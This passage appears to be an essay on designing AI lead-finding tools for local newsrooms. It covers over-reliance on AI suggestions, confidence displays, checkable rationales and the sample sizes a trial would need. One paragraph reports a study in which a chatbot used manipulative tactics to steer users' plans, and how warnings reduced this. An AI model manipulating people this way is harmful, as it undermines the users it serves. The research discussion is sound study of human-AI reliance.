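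A later study, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), found that the benefit of judging first can disappear once people see the AI's answer. Participants judged from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. In a case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. The first group then saw the assessment too, and both groups could confirm or change their answers. After that, 43% of the first group and 34% of the second were right, which was not a significant difference. In a second experiment, with 260 people, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others ended up right on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

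*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar effect in pathology, where people moved their assessments about halfway towards the AI's on average, and further under time pressure. A newsroom that asks for a first judgement should therefore save it, so that a colleague can look at both answers if the reporter changes her mind after reading the rationale. Agudo and colleagues likewise recommend that a third party settle disagreements between person and AI.

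A reporter can't judge a lead from a 64-page paper without reading it, which is the work the tool is meant to save. As a compromise, the tool could first show her only the title and the quoted passage. She would mark the paper as worth pursuing or not, then see the score and the rationale. This might take ten seconds per paper. A first judgement is easier for homepage placements, because the editor often already knows the articles.

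### State uncertainty where it means something

A confidence figure helps only if the tool is wrong more often when its confidence is low. In *Show me the evidence*, people accepted 63% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that wrong verdicts were as common at high certainty as at low, so the figures changed people's decisions but could not help them identify the right verdicts. Written explanations of the uncertainty had no significant effect on reliance, and some participants found them confusing. Buçinca and colleagues also tested a confidence figure, which made no significant difference.

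A newsroom can replace the model's own confidence estimate with the model's track record. A reporter learns more from "Editors pursued 22 of the last 40 suggestions with this score" than from "confidence: high", and anyone with the log can check the figure.

Warnings about a particular problem may work better than general statements of doubt. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics to steer them. They followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time when warned at the moment of manipulation. People who also had to write a reply to the warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other rate. With 30 people per group, the study could have missed small differences, but its results don't support requiring a written reply.

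In a newsroom tool, such a warning might read "The number in this rationale does not appear on the cited page", and it should appear rarely. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which measures meant to make people think worsened their reliance on automation. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

### Keep the details one click away

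The quotation and the rationale belong on the main screen because people seldom open what they can't see. The separate scores, earlier stories and ranking history can stay behind a click, so they don't slow down a reporter with ten suggestions to review. An editor investigating a mistake has a reason to look for them. One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs hid the AI's whole suggestion behind a button, which gave people time to think for themselves. But hiding only the evidence while showing the suggestion could make over-reliance worse.

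### Read some of the papers that the tool rejected

None of these changes would reveal stories that the tool left off the list. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of the papers that aren't on it. None of the experiments above tested this, so the argument for it is based on arithmetic.

Eastmere's tool leaves out 48 papers per meeting. Suppose an editor reads five of them after each of 20 meetings, and four of the 100 turn out to be newsworthy. That suggests the tool missed 4% of 960 papers, or about 38 stories. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from 15 to 94, but the newsroom now knows it has a problem. At ten minutes a paper, the reading takes 50 minutes per meeting.

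The editor should see these papers without scores or rationales, because those might lead her to reject a good story. The newsroom can also add her verdicts to the tool's training data, which would then include examples from outside the tool's own past selections.

### A rationale that a reporter can check in a minute

Suppose paper 23 is a 31-page file titled "Home-to-school transport: contract variation", and the rationale reads "High public interest and strong local impact". A reporter can't check this, because it contains no fact from the document. A better version would be:

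> In January, the council would end the free school bus from Northfield, which 214 pupils use. "Route 6 will be withdrawn from 5 January" (page 12). A point against this suggestion is that pupils from low-income families would get free passes for the public bus (page 14). The tool has not checked whether the council has already announced this.

The journalist opens page 12 to check the date and the number of pupils, then page 14 to check the passes. If page 12 gives 24 pupils instead of 214, she finds out before she pitches the story. Her next step, given in the last line, is to search her newspaper's archive.

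This version has 50 words instead of seven, so reading ten like it takes about two minutes. It should appear under a heading such as "Possible story" rather than "Why this paper ranked third", because the bus may not have affected the score. Before claiming that it did, the newsroom would need to change the facts in a copy of the paper and check whether the score changes.

### A trial with journalists

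A researcher could test whether rationales help by randomly assigning journalists to three versions of the same tool: suggestions alone, suggestions with rationales, and suggestions with rationales and quoted evidence. Each journalist should keep the same version throughout, because someone used to seeing quotations may go looking for them after switching to a version without them.

All the journalists would review the same 50 suggestions, ten each morning for five days, from the archive of a town that none of them covers. Fifteen would be bad, and the daily number should vary so that nobody learns to reject three every morning. The bad suggestions should be real mistakes the tool made, shown with their original rationales, because obvious planted errors would make the journalists look more careful than they are. The journalists should also work to their normal morning deadline.

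Three editors would read the full documents and decide which suggestions deserve follow-up, without seeing the scores, the rationales or which suggestions each group had accepted. Editors often disagree about newsworthiness, so the main analysis should use only the suggestions on which all three agree, with the rest reported separately.

The effect of a false statement in a rationale needs a separate measure, because the group without rationales never sees the statement. The researcher could ask journalists to write a two-sentence pitch for each lead they accept, then count how many repeat the false statement.

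*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had participants answer each question before seeing the AI's advice. It warns that people engage less when the question and the advice appear together, which can artificially increase over-reliance. But reporters using a lead-finding tool normally see the suggestion first, so the trial should keep that order for all three groups.

The trial needs four separate results.

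| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Share of the bad suggestions that a journalist accepts |
| Under-reliance | Share of the good suggestions that she rejects |
| Time | Seconds per decision, including any time in the document |
| Trust | A questionnaire at the end, with no questions about the explanations |

A combined score can hide how often people override wrong advice, which is the result that matters most. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Trust can also be a misleading measure. Among Buçinca and colleagues' participants, those who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to replace,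 but not significantly more of its right ones.

Crowdworkers would be easier to recruit than journalists, but they are a poor substitute. In *AI Knows Best?*, crowdworkers who saw only the AI's answer had an over-reliance rate of 76%, compared with 66% for tutors.

### How many journalists would it take?

Suppose journalists accept 40% of bad suggestions, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25% at the usual 5% level of significance. The number of decisions on bad suggestions needed in each group is:

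(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

If every decision came from a different person, that would mean 149 journalists per group. With 15 bad suggestions each, ten journalists might seem enough. But some journalists are more trusting than others, so 15 decisions by one person contain less information than 15 by different people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the researcher must multiply the total by:

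1 + (15 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.4

That gives about 358 decisions, or 24 journalists per group and 72 in all. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Journalists per group |
|---|---|
| As above | 24 |
| 30 bad suggestions each instead of 15 | 20 |
| A stricter threshold, to allow for comparing three groups with each other | 32 |
| A correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 38 |
| A fall to 30% instead of 25% | 57 |

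Doubling everyone's work reduces the number of journalists needed by only four per group, so recruiting more people is better. The last row may be the most realistic, because over-reliance fell by 16 points with Buçinca and colleagues' designs but by only ten when people got links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The calculation also treats the 15 bad suggestions as typical of the tool's mistakes. If two or three are unusually tempting, they could distort the result however many journalists take part.

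A newsroom would learn little from a much smaller trial. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots who got an AI's recommendation were six times as likely to fall for a planted trap as pilots without AI. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 39 times, so the size of the effect is almost unknown.

No local newspaper has 72 journalists to spare, but a group of newspapers might. If each of the 35 Norwegian newsrooms that had Djinn in 2024 contributed two or three, there would be enough for the basic version.

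### What can a small newsroom learn on its own?

Most small newsrooms can't run such a trial. *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* describes local newsrooms as short of staff, training and money, and cites a 2017 survey of more than 2,700 journalists in which only 5% of the news workforce had a technology-based degree. But any newsroom can keep a log. For each suggestion, the log should record the score, the rationale, the reporter's decision and how long it took, whether she opened the link, and what became of the story. When she rejects a suggestion, she can pick a reason from a short list, such as "already covered", "wrong" or "not for us".

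After a few months, the log will show how many accepted leads became stories and which kinds of mistake are most common. If reporters accept nearly everything within five seconds and never open a link, they are probably not checking. An editor can then audit 20 suggestions a month by reading the documents without seeing the scores. She should include some suggestions that reporters rejected, to find out whether they were right to reject them.

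A log can't show whether the rationales caused any of this. Suppose Eastmere's newspaper adds rationales in March and its reporters then accept more good leads. The council may have published its budget that month, giving reporters more good leads to accept.

The newsroom can get closer to an answer if the software hides the rationale for a random half of the suggestions. With ten suggestions a week, three of them bad, a year would give 78 bad suggestions with a rationale and 78 without. This test could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 20%, and an editor would have to judge all 520 suggestions.

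If five newspapers pooled their logs, they would have 390 bad suggestions with rationales and 390 without, enough to detect a fall from 40% to 30%. Because every reporter would see both kinds, differences between trusting and sceptical reporters would largely cancel out. But reporters may apply what they learn from the rationales to suggestions without one, which could make the effect look smaller than it is.
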